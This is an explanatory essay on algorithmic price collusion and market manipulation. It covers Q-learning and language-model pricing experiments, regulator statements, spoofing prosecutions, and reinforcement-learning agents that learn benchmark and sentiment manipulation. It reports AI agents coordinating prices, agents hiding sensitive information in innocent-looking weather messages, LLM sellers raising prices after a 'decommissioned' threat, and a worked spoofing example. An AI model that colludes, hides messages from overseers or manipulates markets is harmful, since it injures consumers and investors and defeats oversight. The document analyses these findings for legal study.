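Researchers have since reproduced the high prices many times but have found less support for the explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The retaliation also appeared. In 1,013 of the pairs, one program cut its price after the other was forced to cut its own. The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and examined what they would do in other situations.

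When the researchers forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other responded by cutting its price in 960 pairs, which is a strange way to deter undercutting. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point, so their recovery after a price cut doesn't show that the programs had detected cheating and then resumed cooperation. The researchers also calculated the best way to exploit each frozen program, which usually wasn't a single round of undercutting. This strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the programs had never found it.

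Calvano and colleagues had themselves noticed that prices returned to the old level from any starting point in 92% of their sessions, and they took this to mean that cooperation restarts after a punishment. They argued that this was not a mere reflex, because after a small forced cut both programs cut their prices further before recovering, which a system drifting back to rest should not do. They also found that, in the version they studied most closely, about half of the sessions ended with each program playing its best response to the other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but they measure the incentive to deviate differently.

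Their test seems more telling because the repeated-game condition requires that no deviation be profitable, and a one-round price cut is only one of many possible deviations. Other experiments they cite support the same conclusion. Hansen and colleagues found that programs charged high prices even when they had no way to punish rivals. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs charged competitive prices once they also estimated what they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

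Customers pay the high price under either interpretation. But a plaintiff might want to use a pattern of retaliation as evidence that two firms had an understanding, and these results suggest that simple programs can produce that pattern without any rule for punishing a firm that undercuts the other.

Pricing programs that have learned to keep prices high together can lose much of that coordination when matched with new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs that had trained in separate pairs, their measure of how far prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop, from a profit gain of 85% to about 20%, before the programs partly relearned to coordinate. Much of the coordination depends on the particular pair of programs, so either firm may break it unintentionally by replacing its program. However, Eschenbaum and colleagues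 found that programs that looked only at their own last price kept colluding with new partners.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no knowledge, a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about business, and a shopkeeper can instruct it in ordinary English. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in nearly the same simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, a separate copy of the model for each firm received both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits. It then wrote down plans and insights for its next turn and set a price. The copies could not exchange messages and were not told that the competitor was also a computer.

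The researchers instructed every model to maximise long-run profit, then added one of two endings. In one, they told the model to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales. They ran each version 21 times.

Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. With the second ending, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. With the first ending, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum. The extra information in the second ending does not explain the difference, because models given the first ending also answered correctly all 20 times they were asked whether undercutting sells more.

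In a third version, which bears directly on the repeated-game formula, the models were told that profit now is always better than profit later. In theory, this should make undercutting more attractive, but prices hardly changed, averaging 1.685. The models' notes were more likely to mention price wars.

Fish and colleagues used those notes to look for a cause. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then went back to early rounds, replaced a model's plans with a single sentence, and let it choose a price again. Sentences such as a warning against drastic price drops raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the model's other notes, which makes the test slightly less clear, but the opposite results are hard to explain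 unless the plans affect the prices.

The evidence that these models punish each other is weaker. In the runs with the highest prices, a 10-cent price cut by one model was followed by a cut of only about 1 cent by its competitor in the next round. That looks too small by itself to make undercutting unprofitable.

The tendency persists in models newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first ending, and prices averaged 1.79. Their follow-up work also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

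Mixing different kinds of program gives less consistent results. When Fish and colleagues gave each of the two firms a different ending, both still charged more than the competitive price. In Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient copies of a DeepSeek language model took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion. When one of them faced a Q-learning program instead, it tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learning program did not respond, whether or not it was still learning.

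### From simulated sellers to petrol stations

Critics say that laboratory markets are too simple to tell us much about real ones. There are usually two sellers with one product each, and demand barely changes. The learning is also extremely slow. At the midpoint of their settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is nearly a century at one price change an hour. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that the programs also have to be unusually similar, and that coordination falls apart with modest differences in patience, data or software design. (Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.)

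They add that high prices are more valuable in some markets than in others. American apartment buildings were about 94% full in February 2026. A landlord whose building is nearly full cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so the two landlords have little to gain from coordinating.

Supporters of the experiments have answered some of these objections. Calvano and colleagues varied demand at random and gave the firms different costs, which reduced the extra profits but did not eliminate them. Slow learning is still a problem, at least for Q-learning. In the experiments with strangers, programs trained against one partner mostly failed to coordinate with another, which weakens the case for training them in a simulation before use. Newer methods may shorten the learning period. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), programs that use neural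 networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs.

Language models are the better reply because they need no separate training period. If prices are set once a day, three hundred rounds take less than a year. But Fish and colleagues concede that their market leaves out many complications of real markets.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) compared local markets with two stations before and after the stations adopted pricing software. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the study found that margins rose when both stations had adopted the software but not when only one had. Doane and colleagues put the increase at roughly 28%.

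If the software had only forecast demand better, it should have helped a station that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests that competition between the stations weakened, but not how this happened. The programs may have learned to avoid undercutting, or they may have followed fixed rules for matching a rival's price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* treats it as an open question whether the trial and error of the simulations resembles what pricing programs do in practice. The German study is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but weaker evidence that programs taught themselves to collude.

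### Why matching a rival's price is lawful

Even if the programs did learn to keep prices high on their own, their owners would not have violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because parallel prices alone are not enough to establish a violation. The Third Circuit restated this rule in the Atlantic City case.

The experiments weaken only one reason for the rule, the assumption that firms can rarely keep prices high together without talking. Two other reasons apply to software as much as to people. First, firms have to watch each other to compete. A hotel that follows a rival's increase uses the same information as one that responds to a rival's discount, and customers want hotels to respond to discounts. Second, it is hard to see what a court would order. A judge can tell conspirators to stop meeting, but a judge who told two hotels to ignore each other's prices would soon be supervising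 their rates.

The European ban on "concerted practices" reaches further than the American one, as the case of the Lithuanian travel agencies showed. But Linklaters' *Agentic AI* notes that without an agreement or concerted practice, it is not unlawful in itself for firms to behave alike. It adds that enforcers have long struggled to distinguish such conduct from illegal price signalling, in which a firm uses its prices or announcements to tell rivals what it intends to do.

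AI agents (language-model systems that act with little supervision) make this distinction harder to draw. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the language model that raised its price also produced text about wanting to foster stability. If a sales manager wrote that in an email before a price increase, a competition authority would treat the email as important evidence. But an agent can produce such text without anyone at the firm reading it, let alone sending it to a rival.

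### What the regulators have said

In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that advanced systems told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate "even without human intent to collude". The CMA also notes that when programs react predictably to each other, the UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

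The CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy the effects of coordination without establishing whether the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. This avoids the question of intent, but the CMA then makes no finding that anyone colluded.

The CMA suggests that firms using language models to set prices test how the system responds to different prompts and add explicit instructions against collusion. Testing is probably the more useful suggestion, because in Fish and colleagues' third version, an instruction that should have made competition fiercer had almost no effect.

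The CMA also raises the possibility that agents will communicate secretly. It cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Agents may not need to hide what they share. Fish and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, in which language models that had a way of communicating used it to collude. In such a case the two sides would have communicated, and the dispute would be over whether the firms are bound by what their agents did. Speakers at a June 2026 panel, summarised in the Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude*, warned companies not to assume that handing pricing decisions to software reduces their responsibility.

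On 3 September 2026, the European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 102, the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, says that under the guidelines, shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance, in which several firms count as dominant together, even without an agreement. But the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, and two hotels with separate programs and high prices have neither shared an algorithm nor shut anyone out. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the Commission has also indicated that it has several investigations into algorithmic pricing under way.

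The OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy countries, has discussed the problem since at least 2017, when it published a paper on algorithms and collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* groups that paper with other works on whether laws that require an agreement can reach autonomous programs, and on who should be liable when no human intended to collude. Fish and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD background note when they describe autonomous collusion as the hardest form of algorithmic collusion to regulate and the hardest to sustain.

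### Choosing a program that is known to collude

So far the hotel owners have not known what their programs were doing. Suppose a consultant tells one of them that her program keeps rates high because the program at the hotel across the street responds to every cut with one of its own, and that another product would compete harder. She decides to keep her current program.

The US Justice Department's most relevant statement is *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, who leads its criminal antitrust enforcement. Glad said that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". He said the issue is whether a person "knowingly used a system" to do what they "could not lawfully do directly". He also warned companies that saying "The model did it" is no substitute for compliance.

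Applied literally, the test clears the hotel owner. She could lawfully have matched her rival's prices by hand, so she has not used the program to do anything forbidden. Glad accepted that Section 1 requires a meeting of minds, and his examples involve more than separate programs, such as competitors knowingly feeding confidential data into the same model or a conspirator sending an AI agent to coordinate with the others. He also said he was not previewing a charging theory.

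Her decision is also weak as a plus factor, because keeping a profitable program makes sense whether or not she has an agreement with the hotel across the street.

Her position would change if the owners talked. Suppose each mentions at a trade conference that she is keeping her program because it avoids price wars. A court could treat those remarks as an exchange of assurances, and the programs as the means of carrying out an agreement, like the code the poster sellers wrote. In the EU, one owner's remark might be enough if the other heard it, said nothing and kept using her program.

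Intent is difficult to assign when each owner knows how her own program behaves and guesses that the other knows too, but they never discuss it. Choosing a program is then a move in a repeated game, and switching to a more aggressive one is a form of undercutting. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different prompts, the firm with the more aggressive prompt earned more than its rival. An owner who knows this and keeps the gentler program seems to be counting on her competitor to do the same.

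A plaintiff could argue that this would be irrational without an agreement. The owner would reply that predicting what a competitor will do is not the same as making an agreement with them, and under current American law she would probably win. Judge Bea saw nothing unlawful even in competitors knowingly using the same software, and these two owners know less about each other than those competitors did.

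## How do prosecutors prove what a trader meant a program to do?

The poster sellers on Amazon agreed on their prices before they wrote the code. Some traders have likewise decided to manipulate a market and then commissioned a program to do it. A person clearly has the guilty mind in such cases, but a trader's intent can be harder to prove than a price-fixing agreement, because sellers who fix prices have to communicate with each other, while a trader can manipulate a market alone without telling anyone why.

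### How spoofing works

Most of the cases concern futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as copper, at a set price on a later date. The exchange's order book for each contract lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell and the number of contracts at each price, but not the traders' names. A trader can cancel an order until someone accepts it. As Judge Kirsch explains in *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), traders assume that every order is genuine, so even an order that nobody has accepted can move the price.

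Suppose the most anyone will pay for a contract is $100 and the least anyone will accept is $103. A trader places a small order to sell five contracts at $102, which she wants filled. She then places two large buy orders that she doesn't want filled, one for 60 contracts at $100 and one for 60 at $101.

| Price | Order book before | Order book with her orders |
|---|---|---|
| $104 | 20 for sale | 20 for sale |
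| $103 | 15 for sale | 15 for sale |
| $102 | none | 5 for sale (genuine) |
| $101 | none | 60 wanted (spoof) |
| $100 | 15 wanted | 75 wanted (60 of them spoof) |
| $99 | 20 wanted | 20 wanted |

Other traders see only the totals. A moment ago, there were orders to buy 35 contracts and sell 35. Now there are orders to buy 155 and sell 40, and the price seems about to rise. Someone hurries to pay $102 for her five contracts, and she cancels both large orders.

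She then runs the scheme in reverse, with a small order to buy five contracts at $101 and large orders to sell at $103 and $102. The price now seems about to fall, so someone sells her five contracts at $101, and she cancels the large orders again. She has made $1 on each contract. Her main risk is that another trader accepts a large order before she can cancel it, leaving her with 60 contracts she never wanted. A program that cancels within milliseconds makes this much less likely.

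### The moment of placing the order

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in 2010, in section 6c(a)(5) of title 7 of the US Code. Guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, gives the statutory definition as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (CFTC 2013).

Apart from that intent, little of what the trader did is unusual. Traders are allowed to place large orders, trade on both sides of a market and cancel quickly. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders, according to one figure cited in court. The exchange's records of an order look the same whether the trader meant to cancel it all along or changed her mind half a second later. Prosecutors don't have to show that the price moved. Civil cases require proof of the same intent, according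 to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*.

### Coscia's decoys

In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which worked much like the invented trader above. The appeal judgment, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), describes one round in the copper market. Coscia's program sold five contracts, briefly offered 184 for sale to bring the price down, and then bought five back one tick lower. A tick is the smallest step by which the price can move. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks, the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

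A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, upheld the conviction in 2017.

Coscia had clearly cancelled nearly all his large orders, so the jury had to decide whether he intended to do so when he placed them. The most direct evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. He also explained that the programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or once the small order on the other side had gone through, or as soon as another trader accepted part of the large order.

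The trading records matched his account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were. Other high-frequency traders left 65% of their large orders open for more than a second, compared with 0.57% for Coscia. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader he had looked at in that period who canceled small and large orders at completely different rates. Comparing small and large orders is more useful than looking only at the low fill rate for large ones, because any order that lasts a few milliseconds is unlikely to trade.

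When the CFTC questioned him before the trial, Coscia said he had noticed that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. Asked why only the large orders had rules to stop them from trading, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said the rules reduced his risk. His lawyers argued that the orders were real, since anyone fast enough could accept them, and some traders did.

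Using a program probably made the case against Coscia easier to prove, because he had set the rules for cancelling orders before he placed any of them. A trader who cancels by hand can say that he changed his mind, and for any one order that may be true.

He also argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks, as if the industry agreed on a definition, which he said it did not. He asked how a prosecutor could distinguish his cancellations from everyone else's. The court replied that the statute defines the word in parentheses immediately after it, and that his conduct fell well within that definition. It added that the intent requirement prevents arbitrary prosecutions, because prosecutors can charge only people they believe a jury will find intended to cancel from the start.

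Honest traders can learn from that last point what they must not intend, but not how a jury will know that they didn't intend it. The judges came closer to answering this when they compared Coscia's orders with lawful ones that also cancel automatically. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, cancels itself if too few traders want to accept it for it to trade in full at once. The judges said that such orders are designed to trade if certain conditions are met, while Coscia's were designed to avoid trading. His cancellation rules support this, because they withdrew his orders when someone had begun to accept them.

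### Prosecuting the programmer

Park was a witness against his client. In the next major case about spoofing software, the client testified and the programmer was on trial.

The client was Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose spoofing allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. He later hired Edge Financial Technologies, a small Illinois company founded by Jitesh Thakkar, to write custom trading software. The software's main feature was a "Back-of-Book" function, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) describes in detail.

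The exchange put orders at the same price in a queue, and enlarging an order sent it to the back. When enough new orders had joined the queue behind Sarao's, the function reduced his order by one contract and then increased it by one, which sent it to the back again. If another trader still accepted any part of it, the function cancelled the rest. Sarao could therefore display large orders at the best price, where they looked genuine, with little risk that they would trade.

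Sarao's own intent was clear. A Department of Justice charging document quotes an email in which he told an unnamed programmer, "If I am short I want to spoof it", meaning that he wanted to push the market down. He pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors.

Thakkar had not placed any of the orders. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, prosecutors charged him in 2018 with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing. Their theory on the spoofing counts was that he had aided and abetted Sarao, so the jury had to consider what he knew about Sarao's plans. His lawyers said that the software had lawful uses, such as creating "fill and kill" orders, which trade whatever they can and cancel the rest. They compared him to a mobile phone salesman whose customer later uses the phone in a drug deal.

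The defence explains the automatic cancellation better than it explains the queue feature. A trader who wanted his orders filled seems to have little reason to pay for software that kept sending them to the back of the queue. But even if an expert could easily see the code's purpose, the prosecution still had to connect that purpose to Thakkar.

The trial judge dismissed the conspiracy charge midway through the 2019 trial because prosecutors had not shown an agreement between the two men. According to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, he had also refused to instruct the jury on wilful blindness (deliberately not checking). He called what remained a "thin case". The jurors split 10–2 for acquittal, and two weeks later the government dropped the charges. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) notes that the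 Justice Department had then won only one of three spoofing trials, Coscia's.

The CFTC had also sued Thakkar and Edge. The agency agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar personally, and Edge agreed to settle for $72,600 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). The settlement consisted of Edge's $24,200 fee for the software plus a penalty of twice that amount.

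The settlement order states that Edge knew what Sarao planned. Its employees had exchanged many emails with him and, in at least one online meeting, watched him place simulated orders and explain how he wanted the software to cancel them. Their written statement of work recorded that "he doesn't want to be hit" on these orders, meaning he did not want anyone to trade with them. However, Edge settled without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial. The order also attributes the knowledge to the company, which is easier than proving beyond reasonable doubt what Thakkar himself understood.

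### Athena's emails

Traders can also manipulate prices with orders they intend to carry out. In 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, brought its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. According to the SEC (2014), the firm, Athena Capital Research, used an algorithm called Gravy to influence the closing prices of thousands of shares on Nasdaq over six months in 2009.

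Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at 4 p.m. Starting ten minutes earlier, it announces which shares have more closing orders to buy than to sell, or the reverse. When a share had more buy orders, Athena would place an order to sell it in the auction and then buy it in the ordinary market, mostly in the last two seconds. This pushed up the market price, and the auction price with it, so Athena sold its shares for more. In those final seconds, the firm accounted for over 70% of trading in the affected shares.

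A firm that has promised to sell shares at the close needs to acquire them, and buying them late is not in itself illegal, so the SEC needed evidence that Athena wanted to move the price. Carberry, Little and Pell (2014) point out in *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* that the agency relied on numerous internal emails for this. In some, Athena's staff called the strategy "owning the game". Another, quoted in Katten's *Bridging the Week* (2014), described a buying pattern with "a crescendo at the end".

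The second email seems more damaging, because a firm that simply needed shares would try to buy them cheaply and would have little reason to plan a burst of buying when it would raise the price most. "Owning the game" could be a boast about beating competitors. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court decided whether the emails were enough to prove intent.

If a firm did something similar on a futures exchange today, the case might not depend on such emails. The 2010 statute that bans spoofing also prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period.

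### When there is no code to read

Prosecutors have also won without any design documents. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan and entered their orders by hand. At trial they barely disputed that their trades followed the pattern of spoofing, but argued that the government could not prove their intent. In 100 episodes that an expert examined, other traders accepted 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's alleged spoof orders and 79.11% of those in his genuine orders. Nowak's figures were similar.

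Three former colleagues who admitted their own spoofing testified about Smith and Nowak's intent, as Park had about Coscia's. One said that the two men had taught him how to spoof, and that Smith had explained that "size moves the market". Another said that before a compliance review, Nowak had coached him to remember that they had intended to trade every order. The jury still deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before convicting both men of spoofing and fraud. It acquitted them of conspiracy. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in August 2025.

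The same ruling upheld the conviction of a third trader, Christopher Jordan, who admitted spoofing but denied that he had intended to defraud anyone. The trial judge told the jury that Jordan had to be aware of the nature of his conduct but did not have to know that it broke federal law. A trader who places orders to mislead the market therefore cannot defend himself by saying that he thought it was allowed.

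A CFTC case against another firm, Logista Advisors, ended differently in December 2025. The agency alleged that Logista's chief executive had placed hundreds of large orders for oil and gas futures that he intended to cancel. According to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025), the defendants argued that no documents supported the allegation, that the agency relied mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures, and that the orders looked like those of other firms in a fast-moving market. The CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently before the judge ruled on these arguments. The agency may have had other reasons for dropping the case, but the outcome suggests that intent is much harder to prove from trading records alone.

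Those records can also be hard to interpret if a trader spreads the scheme across several markets, because no single order book shows all of it. In May 2026, the CFTC fined a trader $200,000 over about 50 alleged instances of spoofing in 2019. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), he placed spoof orders mainly in one type of US Treasury bond futures and genuine orders in related futures and the bonds themselves.

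Mingran Wang, a fund manager who pleaded guilty to securities fraud in June 2026, had tried to make his spoofing harder to detect. He allegedly spoofed more than 3,000 times in thinly traded shares, placing the spoof orders at one brokerage and the genuine ones at another, often in his wife's name. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026) quotes notes that investigators say they found on his computer, including "Most important thing is to hide" and a reminder to "randomize the pattern as much as possible". Following that advice well would have made statistics less useful against him, but his notes gave prosecutors better evidence of his intent than the trades could.

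There might be no such notes for an autonomous trading program, because it can do things nobody planned. It is unclear how the spoofing law would apply to a system that places and withdraws orders "based on its own logic", according to a LexBlog article about AI agents that trade for retail investors.

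## What if a trading program discovers manipulation by itself?

In the spoofing cases, a trader decided to mislead the market and then placed the orders himself or had a program written to do it. A program that learns by trial and error can end up making similar trades without anyone deciding on them. Researchers have trained programs that behave much like the imaginary fund's program described earlier, which buys heavily during the window that sets a benchmark.

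### Losing money to move a benchmark

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark. One trader also had a stake in the benchmark, so it could profit by moving it. The other traders followed "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple rules with a large random element. The manipulator was tested with similar simple rules and with strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network.

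The manipulator earned less from its trades than it would have by trading normally, but its gains on the benchmark more than made up the difference. The other traders also earned less in the market. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that manipulation would also harm anyone who held the opposite position on the benchmark, including people who never traded in that market.

Suppose a fund holds a contract that gains $500,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. Its program buys 100,000 shares during the window and resells them for an average of 20 cents less per share, losing $20,000. The purchases raise the benchmark by 10 cents, so the contract gains $50,000. The program receives the net gain of $30,000 as its reward and becomes more likely to buy in the window again. If the reward had counted only the trades, it would have been −$20,000, and the program would have learned to stop.

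With these figures, the fund breaks even on manipulation if the contract gains $200,000 for each dollar the benchmark moves, and it profits if the contract is bigger. An engineer may add the contract to the program's reward only so that the program manages the fund's whole portfolio, but this also rewards the program for moving the benchmark.

### Pumping prices and posting about shares

A program can also profit from moving prices without holding any outside contract. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied a market in which large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones. In their main example, making an order ten times as large increases its lasting effect on the price by about 26%.

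Suppose every order moves the price by $1, whatever its size. A trader buys ten shares one at a time, paying $100 for the first and $109 for the last, or $1,045 in total. The price is now $110. She sells all ten in a single order for $1,100 and makes $55, minus the extra cost of trading in bulk. She has made this profit by pushing the price up and selling, without learning anything about the company.

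The program in the experiment started with no information about how orders affected prices. It had to begin and end each session with no shares, but it found profitable strategies of this kind when prices were moderately volatile. In those conditions, it did better than a conventional method that started with the right formula but had to estimate the numbers in it from limited data. The conventional method did better in calm markets, and neither method worked in very volatile ones because random price changes hid the effect of the trades.

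The researchers had set up the market so that moving the price was the only way to make money on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a program can discover a manipulative strategy where one exists, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a market with many honest ways to profit.

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a learning program trade shares in a simulated market and choose how positive or negative to be about a company. A language model then wrote a social media post in that tone, and another simulated trader read the posts and bought or sold accordingly. The program's only reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and it learned to increase that reward by manipulating the tone of the posts. In one sample post, for which the program had chosen a very positive tone, the language model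 predicted that Apple shares would soar.

Byrd had given the program control over the tone of posts and included a gullible trader who followed that tone, so the program only had to learn to use one to influence the other. But in his 2022 study, which involved no posts, a learning program found that spoofing was the most profitable strategy when other traders reacted to the order book.

### Trading less, together

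Programs can also learn to trade less than they would if they were competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders know an asset's true value. Suppose the price is $100 and they know the value is $105. Each share they buy earns a profit, but each purchase pushes the price towards $105. If two informed traders compete, both buy a lot and the rising price removes much of their profit. Each would earn more if both bought less.

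The researchers tested pairs of Q-learning programs on this problem, the same basic type that learned to keep prices high in the experiments on sellers. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. The programs could not communicate. The market also contained "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the combined orders.

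Both programs learned to hold back, but for different reasons depending on how much random trading there was.

When there was little, they learned a form of punishment. An unexpectedly large price change suggested that someone had traded too aggressively, and both programs responded by trading aggressively for about two periods, which reduced everyone's profits. The researchers checked this by inserting orders of different sizes into the market. A small order caused no reaction on average, while three larger ones caused about the same reaction, as economists would expect if the programs reacted only when a price change passed a threshold. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for sellers, the programs scored about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

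With a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little about the other program for punishment to work. The programs still made extra profits because of a flaw in how they learned. Sometimes an aggressive order happened to coincide with random orders in the same direction and lost a lot of money. The program then gave that order size a low score and stopped choosing it, so the score stayed too low. But after a lucky result, the program kept repeating the order until its score fell to a realistic level. Over time, both programs abandoned aggressive orders that would have been profitable and traded cautiously.

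Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Making the programs put more weight on future profits increases the first kind of collusion but has little effect on the second. The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach stable behavior. At one period per second, around the clock, that is roughly eight months to 1,600 years, although a firm could do much of the training in a simulation.

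Aaron Brown objects to calling any of this collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he says that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say at the outset that there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". He is right about American antitrust law. The second mechanism doesn't fit the economists' definition either, because it involves no threat of punishment.

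*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) casts some doubt on the punishment as well. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but when one traded more aggressively, the other did not react, and the aggressive trader made more money. With very little random trading, the other trader reacted weakly, but trading aggressively still made more money. These results fit the second mechanism better than the first. They do not refute Dou and colleagues, whose theory says punishment works only if the market also has many investors who trade on price alone, because Tran and Yu used a standard model without such investors.

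Dou and colleagues gave the programs in their main experiments identical settings. They suggest that real trading firms that rely on similar underlying models could form a type of hub-and-spoke conspiracy. This goes too far because current American law would still require an agreement among the firms. Similar models may also make markets work less well. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a market can work well even if individual traders are naive, as long as they make different mistakes, and traders running the same model may make the same ones.

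### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also tested ten language models, including GPT-5.5, as traders in the same market. They prompted the models to maximise total profit and did not mention competition or collusion. None punished a more aggressive rival, and their profits were at or below the competitive level. The researchers also instructed two models to punish rivals, and both were able to do so.

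One small model trained by reinforcement learning made 15% more than the competitive profit in one version of the market, about as much as a cartel would. It had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its prompt, and it did the same when it had no rival. An investigator who looked only at its profits could easily mistake this behavior for collusion.

The results are different when models can talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers traded metals for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message each other tried to coordinate more often. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the margins of error overlap, and the sellers who could talk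 made less profit overall.

Pressure from a boss had a much clearer effect. When the prompt included a message from the chief executive telling sellers to keep their margins healthy or be "decommissioned", the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that the exchange was monitoring messages for collusion and could revoke their licences lowered the average to $86.24 when used alone. With both messages, the average was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference when combined with the chief executive's message. Her message could matter in court, even though she had not asked anyone to collude, because it is evidence of what a person at the firm wanted.

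### Who had scienter?

Under the traditional American test for manipulation of a commodity price, the CFTC would have to prove that the fund could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the fund caused the artificial price, and that it specifically intended to do so. The program's trades might satisfy the first three elements, which concern the market, but the fourth requires a person who aimed to cause an artificial price.

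The test is demanding even when a person makes the trades. The CFTC sued the trading firm DRW over bids it made during the daily window that set the value of a contract it held. In 2018, after a trial, a federal judge in New York ruled for DRW. He held that a trader must intend to create an *artificial* price, not merely to affect the price, and DRW believed that the contract was worth more than its market price. The fund could not easily use this defence, since its program keeps buying shares and reselling them at a loss. Those losses show that the strategy was useful for creating an artificial price, but the CFTC would still need to prove that someone at the fund had adopted it for that purpose.

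Before anyone has noticed the pattern, probably no one intends to manipulate the market. The engineer who wrote the reward and the portfolio manager who switched the program on both wanted profit. Attribution does not help the CFTC either, because no employee had an intent to manipulate that could be attributed to the firm.

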